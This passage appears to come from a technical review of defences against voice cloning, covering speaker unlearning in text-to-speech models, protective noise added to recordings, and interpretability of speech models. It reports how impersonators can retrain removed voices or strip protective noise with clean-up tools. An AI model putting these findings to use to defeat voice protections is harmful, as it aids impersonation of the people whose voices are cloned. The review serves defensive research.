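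Lee, Shin and Lee argue that retraining methods can't block people from outside the training data, who are likely to make most of the removal requests. But Kim, Kim and colleagues had already used TGU to remove one such person from VoiceBox, reducing similarity from 0.678 to 0.186. People outside the training data may even be easier to remove. Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues found this in *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (2026) with StyleTTS2, which uses a diffusion model to produce a vector for the speaker's style. TGU does need more audio, though, and the speakers removed from VoiceBox had about 20 minutes each.

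Blocking one person could also stop the model from working for people who sound similar, but TGU largely avoided this. Kim, Kim and colleagues selected retained recordings whose similarity to a forgotten speaker's recording exceeded 0.40, and found that the clones were almost as good as before (0.622, down from 0.637). An impersonator might be able to exploit this precision by altering a forgotten speaker's recording just enough for the model to treat it as someone else's, but the experiments did not test this.

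There is no comparable result for TruS. Lee, Shin and Lee assumed that it would never act on a retained speaker, so they reused the scores of the unmodified F5-TTS. A real service would have to compare each reference recording with its list of blocked people, and mistakes at that stage could be common. Lertpetchpun and colleagues tried a simple filter that replaced any reference recording too similar to a blocked speaker's. With one blocked speaker and the recognition model's default threshold, similarity for retained speakers fell from 0.87 to 0.63, the same as for the blocked speaker, so the filter must have replaced almost everyone's recording. When the researchers gave the filter each speaker's identity, similarity for retained speakers stayed at 0.87.

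A stricter threshold would help, but the problem grows with the list. If the check wrongly matches a customer to any one blocked person with probability *q*, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match among *M* blocked people is

$$1-(1-q)^M.$$

With an error rate of one in a thousand and a thousand people on the list, 63 per cent of innocent customers would match somebody.

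### When the weights are public

Like OpenAI's output classifier, TruS can protect people only on a service that the developer controls. TGU changes the model's weights, so copies of the modified model include the changes, but they have no effect on copies of the original model that people have already downloaded.

Someone with the altered weights could also try to train the voice back in. Kim, Kim and colleagues did this with 15 minutes of audio from each of the ten forgotten speakers, and similarity rose to 0.735, slightly above the original model's. The model became poor at imitating anyone else, but that may not matter to an impersonator with one target. With one minute from each speaker, similarity stayed at 0.162. This is encouraging for people with little audio online, although a different training method might recover their voices. They also point out that someone with enough audio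 could train a different text-to-speech model. Public figures, who have hours of speech online, would therefore gain little from TGU.

### Many speakers and repeated requests

Lertpetchpun and colleagues removed 1, 15 and 100 speakers from StyleTTS2. Their strongest method, an adaptation of TGU, trains the model towards the style of a random retained speaker and away from the styles of forgotten speakers. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen output for a retained speaker is more similar to its reference than one for a forgotten speaker is to its own. An AUC of 0.5 means neither group's outputs tend to be more similar to their references.

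| Speakers removed | Similarity: forgotten | Similarity: retained | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 15 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

These similarities come from a recognition model that gives much higher scores to voices from different people than the one used with VoiceBox. The method succeeded with one speaker, but the word error rate for that speaker rose from 2.7 to 7.9 per cent.

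Lertpetchpun and colleagues also warn that the replacement voice may resemble another forgotten speaker. When they removed 100 speakers, the replacement voice's similarity to its closest match among the other 99 averaged 0.91. This is weak evidence of a leak, because almost any voice will resemble someone's in a group that large, and the average was 0.94 when they substituted a retained speaker's recording.

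Requests to remove speakers also arrive one at a time. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference*, applied TGU to VoiceBox for three speakers in turn, without reusing earlier speakers' recordings, and compared it with their own method, CORTIS.

| Method | First speaker's similarity after request 1 | After request 2 | After request 3 | Retained speakers after request 3 |
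|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGU | 0.164 | 0.612 | 0.603 | 0.582 |
| SGU | 0.165 | 0.178 | 0.233 | 0.315 |
| CORTIS | 0.162 | 0.185 | 0.172 | 0.557 |

Removing a second speaker with TGU restored most of the model's ability to imitate the first. Each round of training also rewards the model for imitating the retained speakers, and this ability extends to anyone it isn't currently being trained to avoid, including speakers removed earlier.

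CORTIS protects earlier removals in two ways. It updates only the 30 per cent of weights that matter most for the new speaker relative to retained and previously forgotten ones. It also removes from each update *δ* any movement along the main directions *U* in which earlier removals changed the weights:

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta - UU^{\top}\delta.$$

CORTIS drops the part of each new update that lies along the directions of earlier removals. If an earlier removal used the direction (1, 0) and the new update is (3, 4), CORTIS applies only (0, 4). Without this step, the first two removed speakers' similarities rose to 0.334 and 0.397 by the third request. With it, all five removed speakers in a longer test stayed below 0.2, but similarity for retained speakers fell from 0.649 to 0.527. It would have to fall much more slowly for a service that receives thousands of requests. Each request also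 took about 3.5 hours on two large graphics cards.

### Keeping a description of a voice in order to refuse it

A company has to be able to recognise a voice to refuse it, so TruS keeps a pool of speaker embeddings from everyone who has opted out. This means that even people who want a company to stop holding their voice data must let it keep some. Speech recognition has the same problem. *Inference-Time Target Speaker Unlearning in LLM-Based Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) describes a way to stop a recogniser from transcribing certain people, and the method also needs voice samples from them.

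Kim, Kang and colleagues call this the data retention paradox. With TGU, a company could avoid reviving earlier speakers by keeping everyone's recordings and repeating the whole removal after each request. CORTIS lets the company delete the recordings, but it must still keep information computed from them about which weights mattered for earlier speakers and the directions in which removing those speakers changed the model. Nobody appears to have tested whether this information could identify a person or help rebuild a voice. The altered model can also reveal who was removed, since anyone can try to clone a person's voice and see whether it works.

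*Alania-2* (2026), which describes a Turkish text-to-speech system, reports that its developers never store speaker embeddings. The service therefore has no list against which to check a new recording. The developers ask users to state that they have the speaker's consent, and for higher-grade clones they also require a live reading that matches the voice. For instant clones, the statement is the only barrier, and public figures have no specific protection.

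### Codec-token models

VoiceBox, F5-TTS and StyleTTS2 use flow matching or diffusion. Kim, Kang and colleagues leave codec-token models such as VALL-E to future work, and no published work seems to have tested speaker unlearning in these models.

TGU's training targets could probably be adapted to a codec-token model that can speak without a reference recording. The effect of steering at run time is harder to predict because a codec-token model receives its own output as input. If steering changed the voice in the first few tokens, the model might continue in the new voice without further steering. The effects of continued steering could also build up and damage the speech, as they did in the experiments on speaking rate.

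In a two-stage system such as CosyVoice 2, engineers would also have to remove the speaker from both the speech-token model and the decoder.

### Whether people still hear the person

Almost all these results are speaker-similarity scores. The exception is a listening test by Kim, Kim and colleagues, in which 25 people rated how similar two recordings sounded on a scale from 1 to 5. For forgotten speakers, clones from the original VoiceBox scored 4.44 and output from TGU scored 1.28. The researchers asked listeners to consider background noise and speaking style as well as the voice, which may explain why two real recordings of the same person scored only 3.89. Even so, the drop from 4.44 to 1.28 is so large that most listeners must have heard a different person.

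TruS has no such test, and its similarity of 0.48 is hard to interpret. Kim, Kang and colleagues found that real recordings of different people rarely scored above 0.32, and recordings of the same person rarely scored below 0.46. TruS's output would fall just inside the range for the same person, but Lee, Shin and Lee used a different recognition model, ECAPA-TDNN, so these limits may not apply.

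ECAPA-TDNN may also measure partial resemblance poorly. In *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained recognition models in 35 ways and compared their scores with listeners' ratings of how alike different people sound. A model's accuracy at recognising speakers had almost no relation to how well its scores matched listeners' ratings (a rank correlation of 0.07). Two versions of ECAPA-TDNN trained with different objectives had the same error rate, but their scores correlated with the ratings at 0.41 and 0.11, and the version with the lower correlation used the objective normally used for ECAPA-TDNN.

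Recognition models can also miss accent. In *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents. Listeners judged the accented clones to be less like their originals than the standard clones were like theirs. Five recognition models showed no such difference after the researchers adjusted for variation among each speaker's own recordings. Tests that rely on recognition models could therefore miss a failure of unlearning in which a model changes the timbre but keeps an accent that friends would recognise. The risk is particularly high for TruS because it is meant to preserve prosody, which also helps people recognise a speaker.

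A listening test with people who know the speaker should allow for some false matches. Tang and Groh found that listeners said "same person" 27 per cent of the time when they compared a real recording with a clone of somebody else of the same sex, accent group and age range. If the speaker's friends and family matched an unlearned model's output to the speaker no more often than that, the voice would have been removed as far as impersonation is concerned.

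## Protecting recordings with added noise

Speaker unlearning depends on the company that runs the model, but people can also protect their own voices by altering recordings before publishing them. A protective perturbation is a faint change that leaves a recording sounding like the same person but makes cloning from it fail.

An impersonator can also clone a voice by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on many recordings of the person. This takes more work than zero-shot cloning but can give a better copy, and it also works with models that can't clone from a few seconds of audio. A perturbation against fine-tuning has to stop the model's weights from adapting to the voice, rather than mislead a model whose weights are fixed, as in zero-shot cloning.

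### Moving the speaker embedding

In many cloning systems, a network called the speaker encoder produces the speaker embedding. AntiFake, a tool that later studies often use for comparison, searches for noise that moves this embedding away from the real speaker's. Yu, Zhai and Zhang (2023), in *AntiFake*, write the problem as

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(g(x+\delta),\, g(x)\big) - \alpha M(\delta) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad H(x+\delta) \approx H(x).$$

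Here *x* is the recording, *δ* is the added noise, *g* is the speaker encoder and *D* is the distance between two embeddings. *M* measures how noticeable the noise is, *α* is the weight given to *M*, and *H* is the identity a listener hears. The full problem also requires that a clone made from *x* + *δ* sound like someone else to a listener and fail a speaker-recognition test.

A simplified example shows how faint noise can have a large effect. Suppose one number in the embedding is a weighted sum of the audio samples, and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. A four-second clip at 16,000 samples a second has 64,000 samples. If we change each sample by 0.001 in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel, and the number typically moves by about 0.025. If we instead match each direction to the sign of the weight, the effects add up to 6.4, about 250 times as much, with noise of the same strength.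 Real encoders are more complicated than a weighted sum, so the software has to recalculate the best direction after each small step. AntiFake takes 1,000 steps.

Moving the embedding as far as possible may turn the clone into silence or whistling, which would alert the impersonator. AntiFake therefore either limits the distance or steers the embedding towards that of another real speaker.

Yu and colleagues started with 600 clones that had passed one of three speaker-recognition systems. When they made the clones from protected recordings instead, at least 98.5 per cent failed. People rated these clones about 4.9 out of 5 for how different they sounded from the real speaker.

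### Leaving a model little to learn

During fine-tuning, a model adjusts its weights to reduce its training loss, the error between its output and the recordings. One might expect a protective perturbation to increase this loss. SafeSpeech instead makes the loss small from the start, so that training has little error left to correct. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSpeech*, calculate the noise on a surrogate, a model that stands in for the impersonator's unknown one:

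$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert m(\hat x) - m(x+\delta) \rVert_1 + \beta L_{\text{noise}} + \alpha L_{\text{hearing}} \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon.$$

Here, *x̂* is the surrogate's output when it receives the protected recording and its transcript, and *m* converts audio to a mel spectrogram. The first term is the training error. *L*<sub>noise</sub> is small when the output resembles random noise, and *L*<sub>hearing</sub> is small when the change is hard to hear. The weights *β* and *α* balance the three terms, and *ε* caps the change to any one audio sample at 8/255, or about 0.03. The surrogate's weights stay fixed, as in *Mitigating Unauthorized Speech Synthesis for Voice Protection* (2024).

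Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned several models on one person's recordings. BERT-VITS2 was the surrogate, and the noise had to transfer to the others.

| Recordings | BERT-VITS2: speaker similarity | Word error rate (%) | StyleTTS2: speaker similarity | Word error rate (%) | VITS: speaker similarity | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 0.604 | 24.0 | 0.587 | 23.5 | 0.652 | 20.2 |
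| Random noise | 0.472 | 27.7 | 0.466 | 23.6 | 0.449 | 33.3 |
| AntiFake | 0.254 | 49.0 | 0.214 | 42.9 | 0.221 | 63.6 |
| SafeSpeech | 0.204 | 99.6 | −0.011 | 57.7 | 0.178 | 93.3 |

Zhang and colleagues argue that methods like AntiFake can't withstand fine-tuning, but in their results AntiFake lowered speaker similarity almost as much as SafeSpeech in two of these three models. SafeSpeech's clearer advantage is that it also made the speech unintelligible. A scammer can still use a fluent clone that doesn't sound like the person recorded, for example to hide their own identity, but has little use for speech that listeners can't understand.

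Random noise alone produced 20 to 43 per cent of SafeSpeech's reduction in similarity across the five models the researchers fine-tuned. SafeSpeech's protection was also weaker in a second test with 18 speakers. Similarity was 0.273 for BERT-VITS2 and 0.267 for StyleTTS2, both above the 0.25 at which the researchers count a voice as cloned, and StyleTTS2's word error rate was only 17 per cent.

SafeSpeech also worked against zero-shot cloning, although its noise was not designed for that. Similarity fell from 0.885 to 0.094 for F5-TTS. FishSpeech was the most resistant of the five models in this test, with a similarity of 0.301 on protected recordings.

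### Audible cost and computing time

Listeners notice these perturbations, although developers often call them imperceptible. In a survey of 80 people, 98 per cent thought a SafeSpeech recording came from the same speaker as the original, but they rated its naturalness at only 3.19 out of 5. The 24 people who tried AntiFake transcribed its recordings correctly and rated their quality at 3.54.

Making the noise quieter weakens the protection. *Silence-the-Mimic* (Xu, 2026) retested AntiFake against FreeVC, which converts one person's speech into another person's voice. When AntiFake gave audio quality five times the usual weight, a speaker-recognition model rejected only 3 per cent of the clones. At half the usual weight, the model rejected 95 per cent, but the predicted quality of the protected recordings fell from 3.80 to 1.57 out of 5.

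Xu's own method relies on masking, the tendency of a loud sound to hide quieter sounds close to it in time and frequency. It estimates how much noise each small region of the spectrogram can hide and, after every step, reduces any noise well above that limit. This removes the need to search for a balance between protection and quality, so 80 steps are enough. The table compares Xu's method with AntiFake and VoiceGuard, an earlier method, on the same graphics card.

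| Cloning model | Clones rejected (%): Xu | AntiFake | VoiceGuard | Seconds per recording: Xu | AntiFake | VoiceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-SoVITS | 95.4 | 72.6 | 95.2 | 1.0 | 38.3 | 30.9 |
| FreeVC | 98.8 | 77.2 | 84.4 | 2.0 | 43.4 | 56.8 |
| QuickVC | 99.6 | 51.2 | 97.8 | 1.8 | 42.6 | 79.7 |
| TriAAN-VC | 65.6 | 67.2 | 67.6 | 4.0 | 57.5 | 156.3 |

These are favourable conditions, because Xu calculated the noise using each cloning model's own speaker encoder. The rates also depend on which recognition system checks the clones. Another system rejected only 68.8 per cent of the GPT-SoVITS clones made from recordings protected by Xu's method.

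AntiFake originally took 197 seconds per clip on an older graphics card, and SafeSpeech takes about 11 seconds to generate noise for a speaker. Other designs reduce the work further. *CloneShield* (2025) describes a single perturbation that protects a group of one person's recordings. *ClearMask* (2025) removes parts of the spectrogram, shifts the style of the audio and adds artificial reverberation rather than noise. Its live version delays speech by only milliseconds.

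### Why protection may fail on another model

Added noise protects a recording only if it changes something the cloning model uses to determine the voice. Yu and colleagues tested this by designing noise to disrupt one speaker encoder at a time, then cloning the protected recordings with five systems. Four are open systems that each use one of these encoders, and the fifth is ElevenLabs, whose encoder is unknown. The table shows the percentage of clones that no longer passed speaker recognition and the predicted quality of the protected recordings.

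| Encoder targeted | AdaptVC | SV2TTS | YourTTS | TorToiSe | ElevenLabs | Quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaIN | 99.6 | 20.4 | 0 | 3.2 | 0 | 3.84 |
| GE2E | 4.8 | 100 | 1.2 | 20.6 | 16.8 | 3.77 |
| H/ASP | 5.6 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 13.6 | 3.80 |
| ViT | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 100 | 8.6 | 3.74 |
| All four | 99.4 | 100 | 99.8 | 99.2 | 97.7 | 3.37 |

Noise that almost always worked on the system with the targeted encoder usually had no effect on the others. The systems differ in other ways too, but the pattern is so regular that the encoder must account for most of it. A company that replaced its speaker encoder could unintentionally undo the protection of every recording already online.

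The encoders seem to rely on different properties of the sound. Yu and colleagues compared each perturbation with a shuffled version of the same strength to see which standard acoustic measurements it changed most. These measurements differed between encoders, and none was important for all of them. The encoders were more consistent with each other on a speaker's sex than on individual identity. When AntiFake steered a recording towards a speaker of the other sex, 82.4 per cent of clones took on that sex, but only 13.6 per cent sounded like the target speaker.

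Targeting all four encoders at once gave much better protection against ElevenLabs but somewhat reduced quality. *E2E-VGuard* (2025) also combines several encoders, because a defender can't know which model an impersonator will choose. Combining encoders doesn't guarantee protection against new systems, however. *De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that speaker-recognition systems accepted at most 6 per cent of clones made from AntiFake recordings when the noise had targeted the cloning model, but between 33 and 46 per cent when the clones came from OpenVoice and SeedVC, which the noise had not targeted.

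ElevenLabs may have become harder to block too. AntiFake stopped 81.8 per cent of ElevenLabs clones in Xu's test, down from 97.7 per cent in the original study. The two studies used different recordings and recognition systems, so the drop may not come from changes to ElevenLabs. In the same test, Xu's method stopped fewer clones, 71.5 per cent, but its recordings had a higher predicted quality, 3.37 compared with 2.30 for AntiFake's.

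Recordings are also harder to protect from models that predict speech tokens, because the voice can reach the output by more than one route, as it does in CosyVoice 2. Noise that misleads only the speaker encoder could leave the tokens almost unchanged. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) instead aims the noise at the tokeniser. On CosyVoice, CosyVoice 2 and Step-Audio-TTS, the noise caused errors in the words and made the voice less similar to the speaker's. The lower similarity might come from the altered tokens or from the noise's effect on the decoder's inputs.

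In *RVCBench*, the broadest independent comparison, Jin, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested SafeSpeech and other methods on 18 cloning models, including CosyVoice 2, Qwen3-TTS and an earlier version of Higgs. SafeSpeech and a variant of it disrupted cloning in most of the models. In MOSS-TTSD and Spark-TTS, however, unoptimised noise also damaged the clones badly, so optimisation may have contributed little there.

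Yu and colleagues tested the effect of changing the speaker encoder fairly directly. No published study appears to have changed only the codec and kept the rest of the model fixed. The 18 models in RVCBench differ in too many other ways to isolate the codec's effect. CosyVoice 3 trained one architecture with several tokenisers, so those versions could be used for the test. Researchers would make noise against one tokeniser, clone the protected recordings with every version, and repeat this for each tokeniser. If the noise worked only against the version whose tokeniser it targeted, changing the codec would be enough to undo the protection.

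Knowing which internal features carry identity in many models could help defenders choose a better target. For example, a perturbation that changed vocal-tract resonances might still work against a different encoder, because listeners also use those resonances to recognise a voice. But for the same reason, listeners would probably hear the change. The noise that is easiest to hide exploits features that a model uses but people don't, and a new model may not use those features.

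### Compression, re-recording and clean-up

Ordinary audio processing usually leaves much of the protection in place. After Xu applied four common kinds of processing to protected recordings, a recognition model still rejected between 91.2 and 99.6 per cent of FreeVC clones, compared with 98.8 per cent without processing. For models fine-tuned on SafeSpeech recordings, MP3 compression raised speaker similarity from 0.204 to 0.261. A denoiser raised it to 0.284 and cut the word error rate from 99.6 to 57.3 per cent. Both similarities are slightly above the researchers' threshold for a successful clone, but far below the 0.604 for unprotected recordings.

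Processing can also damage the speaker's voice, which makes the protection look more durable than it is. Jin and colleagues found that clones made from protected recordings after denoising were still worse than clones made from clean recordings, but the denoiser itself may have caused part of that difference.

When a protected clip is re-recorded by a microphone from a loudspeaker, the sound passes through equipment and a room that the defender doesn't control. Zhang and colleagues report that SafeSpeech was robust in a physical test with continuous protection on site. This is encouraging, but a perturbation would need testing across many rooms, loudspeakers and phones before anyone could rely on it.

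Specialised clean-up damages the protection much more. Fan and colleagues tested cases in which a clone made from the unprotected recording had passed at least one of two speaker-recognition systems. The table shows the percentage of clones made from protected recordings that each system accepted, averaged over five or six cloning models.

| Protection | Before clean-up: system 1 | System 2 | After clean-up: system 1 | System 2 |
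|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 15 | 16 | 66 | 76 |
| AttackVC | 11 | 11 | 75 | 86 |
| VoiceGuard | 4 | 4 | 72 | 83 |

Twenty listeners also judged the clones to be closer to the real speaker after clean-up. In a separate test on one cloning model, Fan and colleagues designed AttackVC's noise with full knowledge of the clean-up, and one recognition system still accepted more than 80 per cent of the clones. They could only approximate the calculations this requires, so a stronger defence may be possible. These tests did not include SafeSpeech, but in its developers' own experiments it kept similarity down to 0.227 after a more general clean-up method.

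*SceneGuard* (2025) argues that imperceptible noise is inherently fragile, and instead adds audible background sound that suits the scene of the recording. The protection held up or improved under five kinds of processing, but it reduced speaker similarity by only 5.5 per cent. The statistical evidence for this reduction is very strong, but it would lower a clone's similarity only from 0.60 to about 0.57, so the voice would probably remain recognisable.

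### Whether it is worth protecting a recording

The best argument for perturbations is that they make cloning harder for people who would otherwise find it easy. Scientific American's *How To Keep AI From Stealing the Sound of Your Voice* describes AntiFake as a way to make voice data harder for criminals to use. Most casual impersonators probably upload a clip to a cheap service and move on to another victim if the result is poor. Unlike consent checks and speaker unlearning, perturbations also don't need the service's cooperation.

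Ning Zhang, one of AntiFake's developers, accepts that the engineering may have to change, but argues in WashU's *Defending your voice against deepfakes* that the strategy will last because AI "remains vulnerable to adversarial perturbations". Even if that is true of every future model, a recording needs noise that works on the particular model an impersonator uses. Once somebody has downloaded the recording, its owner can't update the noise in that copy, and the impersonator can wait for a new cloning model or a better clean-up tool. Fan and colleagues warn that perturbations may give people a false sense of security.

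An impersonator also needs only one usable recording. If protection works on 98.5 per cent of clips and failures are independent, someone with 50 protected clips online has a 53 per cent chance that at least one can be used to clone their voice. Failures may be less independent, since AntiFake can steer all of a person's clips towards the same target. But a single unprotected clip, such as an older recording or a video that a friend posts, would be enough. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people also remove or limit access to unprotected recordings.

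Perturbations therefore most help people who have little audio online and can control what they publish. They help very little for politicians, actors and anyone else with hours of clean speech already online. A video platform could help by adding the noise to every upload and keeping the clean originals private, so that it could replace the noise as cloning models change. However, listeners would hear lower-quality sound, and copies that people had already downloaded would keep the old noise.

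## Why speech output is less well understood than speech input

Engineers could more easily remove a voice or protect a recording if they knew where models represent a voice, but research on speech generation has not yet shown this in much detail. Research on speech recognition has produced more precise findings, including one that linked a common failure to a single attention head.

### Findings from speech recognisers

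Much of the research on speech input focuses on Whisper, an open speech recogniser from OpenAI. Whisper's encoder turns a recording into activations, and its decoder generates the transcript from them. *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) examines Whisper and Qwen2-Audio, which joins Whisper's encoder to a language model.

Whisper sometimes repeats the same words hundreds of times in a transcript. Glazer and colleagues collected 102 recordings likely to trigger this and intervened on one part of the decoder at a time. Changing just one of the decoder's 640 cross-attention heads, which bring in information from the encoder, reduced the repetition by 78.1 per cent.

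Glazer and colleagues also studied plausible mishearings, using 700 synthetic sentences that each contained an unexpected word, such as "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word in 153 of them. Replacing part of the encoder's activations with activations from white noise restored the spoken word in 85 per cent of these cases. This suggests that the encoder already contains expectations about words, although many researchers had assumed that it handles only sound. The 85 per cent figure is probably too high, because the researchers tried every component and seem to have counted an error as fixed if any one change fixed it.

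*AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Whisper and HuBERT and found features for laughter, whispering and individual speech sounds. Adjusting 100 features cut the rate at which Whisper detected speech in non-speech recordings from 37 to 11 per cent, while the word error rate on real speech rose only from 5.1 to 5.5 per cent. The paper reports that over half the features reappeared after retraining from a different random start, but this holds only for later layers. In HuBERT, the share was 70 per cent at layer 10 and 7 per cent at layer 1.

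*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) used the same autoencoders to reduce how often Whisper outputs sentences for clips that contain only noise. A clip counted as a hallucination if it passed Whisper's own filters for silence and low confidence. Steering a few features reduced the rate from 72.6 to 14.1 per cent in a small Whisper model and from 86.9 to 27.3 per cent in a large one. An ordinary steering vector reduced the large model's rate only to 82.4 per cent.

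Feature steering raised the large model's character error rate on one collection of Chinese speech from 10.5 to 66.2 per cent, probably because the autoencoders' training data included no Chinese speech. Even the more mature input-side methods can therefore fail badly outside the data used to develop them.

### How far behind output research is

Several papers from 2026 describe the inner workings of speech models as underexplored, but they usually compare speech with text, not output with input. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) compares speech with text in this way for speech language models in general. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias, notes that researchers have traced gender bias in text models to a small share of neurons and attention heads but have no equivalent result for speech, including speech recognition.

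No survey appears to count interpretability papers on speech input and output separately. The closest count is in *PlanRAG-Audio* (2026), which lists 3,556 entries for speech recognition and 674 for speech synthesis and spoken language generation at Interspeech, a major speech conference, from 2020 to 2025. These figures cover all research on the two subjects, and the recognition total may include narrower categories that are also listed separately. If interpretability papers were split in the same proportion, there would be about five on input for every one on output.

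The dates show a smaller gap. The table gives early examples of each method, although older ones may exist.

| Method | Speech input | Speech output |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | Speech encoders, 2021 | Codec tokens, June 2025 |
| Activation patching | Whisper and Qwen2-Audio, August 2025 | IndexTTS2, 2026 |
| Steering vectors | Whisper, February 2026 | F5-TTS, August 2025 |
| Sparse autoencoders | Whisper and HuBERT, February 2026 | IndexTTS2 and CosyVoice 3, June 2026 |

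Researchers began probing speech input several years before speech output, but they began applying sparse autoencoders to input only a few months earlier. Koriagin and colleagues describe their study of CosyVoice 3 as the first to apply sparse autoencoders to the language model in a text-to-speech system, though the IndexTTS2 study by Du and colleagues seems to have come out slightly earlier the same month.

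Researchers may have applied steering to speech output before speech input. In *Steering Speech-Language Models*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) cite existing work on emotion control in speech synthesis but know of only two training-free methods for models that interpret speech. Their method adds a vector for the task a model should perform. In Qwen2-Audio, it raised emotion-recognition accuracy from 70.0 to 74.2 per cent when combined with a written instruction.

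By late 2026, researchers had applied all four methods to text-to-speech, but they had studied conversational systems much less. Chang and colleagues examined how these systems switch between speaking and listening, but not what determines their tone of voice. Pulak Kuli's *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, from October 2026, is the main study of emotion in Moshi's activations, and most of its results come from sentences that Kuli forced Moshi to produce.

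Kuli also let Moshi answer emotional recordings in its own words. Steering towards sadness raised the classifier's average probability of sadness from 0.113 to 0.313, a much smaller rise than with forced sentences (0.035 to 0.650). Steering towards anger again produced speech that the classifier scored as more happy than angry. Even in this test, the one direct test in conversation, the scores don't separate Moshi's choice of words from its tone.

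### Scoring a word and scoring a tone

In the "white lice" test, a researcher only has to check one word of the transcript. An angry tone cannot be checked this way, because it extends over hundreds of tokens.

Researchers have worked around this, but their methods have limits. The patching study of IndexTTS2 averaged over all the speech tokens, which gave a score that could rise with little change in pitch. Vigneaux and Cole chose to study melody, and Verdini and colleagues chose speaking rate. Both can be measured directly, but studying them can't show how a model produces anger.

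Style also has no agreed reference to measure against. A recording normally has one correct transcript, but an actor can say "I'm fine" angrily in many ways. Kuli compared steered speech with real emotional speech, using a classifier's probabilities and the similarity of its embeddings. Both measures came from emotion2vec, so their agreement is weak evidence that the steered speech expresses the intended emotion. Using a different model as the judge doesn't solve this problem if that model relies on the words. Human listeners can solve it, and several steering studies used 20 to 40, but recruiting people to test every layer and steering strength would be slow and expensive.

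These problems also affect research on speech input when the property of interest isn't a word. Glazer and colleagues identified which of four accents a speaker had from Whisper's activations 97 per cent of the time. But in AudioSAE, Aparin and colleagues had to suppress about 2,000 of 6,144 features to remove accent information, whereas suppressing only tens of features can remove some concepts from text models. Automatic labels were also unreliable. One feature responded to the sound "ba", but the labelling system described it as a man speaking.

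Part of the apparent gap between how well speech input and speech output are understood comes from the difference between words and voice. The clearest results on input concern transcription errors, while accent and emotion are harder to trace in both input and output.

### The decoder and the codebooks

Text output also makes a model's intermediate computation easy to inspect. Glazer and colleagues skipped the last layers of Whisper's encoder and passed the earlier activations to its decoder. In one recording that began "Yes, I need repose", the decoder wrote "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom" when given the activations from layer 26.

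The same method showed that "Kids are talking by the door" appeared in Qwen2-Audio's output for 390 of 400 recordings, whatever language the speaker used. The model had probably memorised the sentence from a collection of emotional speech. Unlike a memorised sentence, a memorised intonation could go unnoticed among hundreds of recordings because a text search would not find it.

In voice models, altered tokens have to pass through the acoustic decoder before researchers can judge their effect. Many text-to-speech studies now include this step, but it adds computation and introduces its own distortions. For example, real recordings lose anger when they pass through Moshi's codec. Researchers have studied decoders themselves less, though *Feature Encoding in VAE-based Audio Decoders* (2026) is a sign that this is changing.

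Codec tokens also make speech output harder to interpret because different modules often predict different levels, sometimes at different times. Chang and colleagues analyzed only level 0, partly to avoid the delay between levels. This made sense for a study of turn-taking, but the levels they left out carry much of the information about the voice. Vigneaux and Cole's token swaps covered the later levels, but only for questions and statements.

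Methods that work on a recogniser may also need changes before they work on a codec. In AudioSAE, Aparin and colleagues tried a sparse autoencoder on the codec EnCodec and abandoned it because the features weren't sparse enough. *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to codecs and measures how well the features support accent classification.

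### Reconstructing the Talker's missing encoder

Outside researchers can't study the internal states of closed systems such as GPT-4o, and even open releases can lack important parts. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3-Omni's Thinker, Talker and acoustic decoder, but not the encoder that had turned its training recordings into tokens. Without that encoder, outsiders who wanted to train the Talker on a new voice couldn't be sure their tokens would match the original ones. Users asked about the encoder on the project's GitHub page from October 2025 to June 2026 but got no official answer.

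Other users had found that Mimi's decoder could turn Qwen3-Omni's tokens into speech. Chen (2026), in *Reproducing the Speech Labels of Qwen3-Omni's Talker*, tested how closely Qwen3-Omni's missing encoder matched Mimi's. Chen first tried to predict Qwen3-Omni's stored token vectors from the vectors in Mimi's codebooks. The matching Mimi level explained between 25 and 89 per cent of the variation, and the other levels explained none. The codec from Qwen3-TTS, which has the same architecture but different weights, explained none either.

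That result showed that Qwen3-Omni uses Mimi's first 16 codebooks, but Alibaba could still have altered the encoder that chooses the tokens. Chen therefore encoded the same recordings with many versions of Mimi and measured how predictable the Talker and its attached module found each version's tokens. For a candidate encoder *C*, the score is

$$\Lambda(C)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=0}^{15}\Big[\log p(c^{\text{ref}}_{t,k})-\log p(c^{C}_{t,k})\Big],$$

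where *T* is the number of frames, *c*<sup>ref</sup> are the tokens from a standard version of Mimi and *c<sup>C</sup>* are the candidate's. A negative score means that the model finds the candidate's tokens more predictable.

Some tokens may simply be easier to predict, so Chen trained 13 small calibration models on tokens from known encoders and scored them in the same way. Tokens from Kyutai's own version of Mimi, run with 16-bit weights, scored −1.21 with the Talker. On average, the Talker assigned each frame of these tokens about 3.4 times the probability it assigned to the standard version's (*e*<sup>1.21</sup>). The calibration model trained on tokens from Kyutai's version also assigned them a higher probability, with a score of −1.96. Models trained on three other versions assigned them a lower probability, with scores from 0.10 to 0.56.

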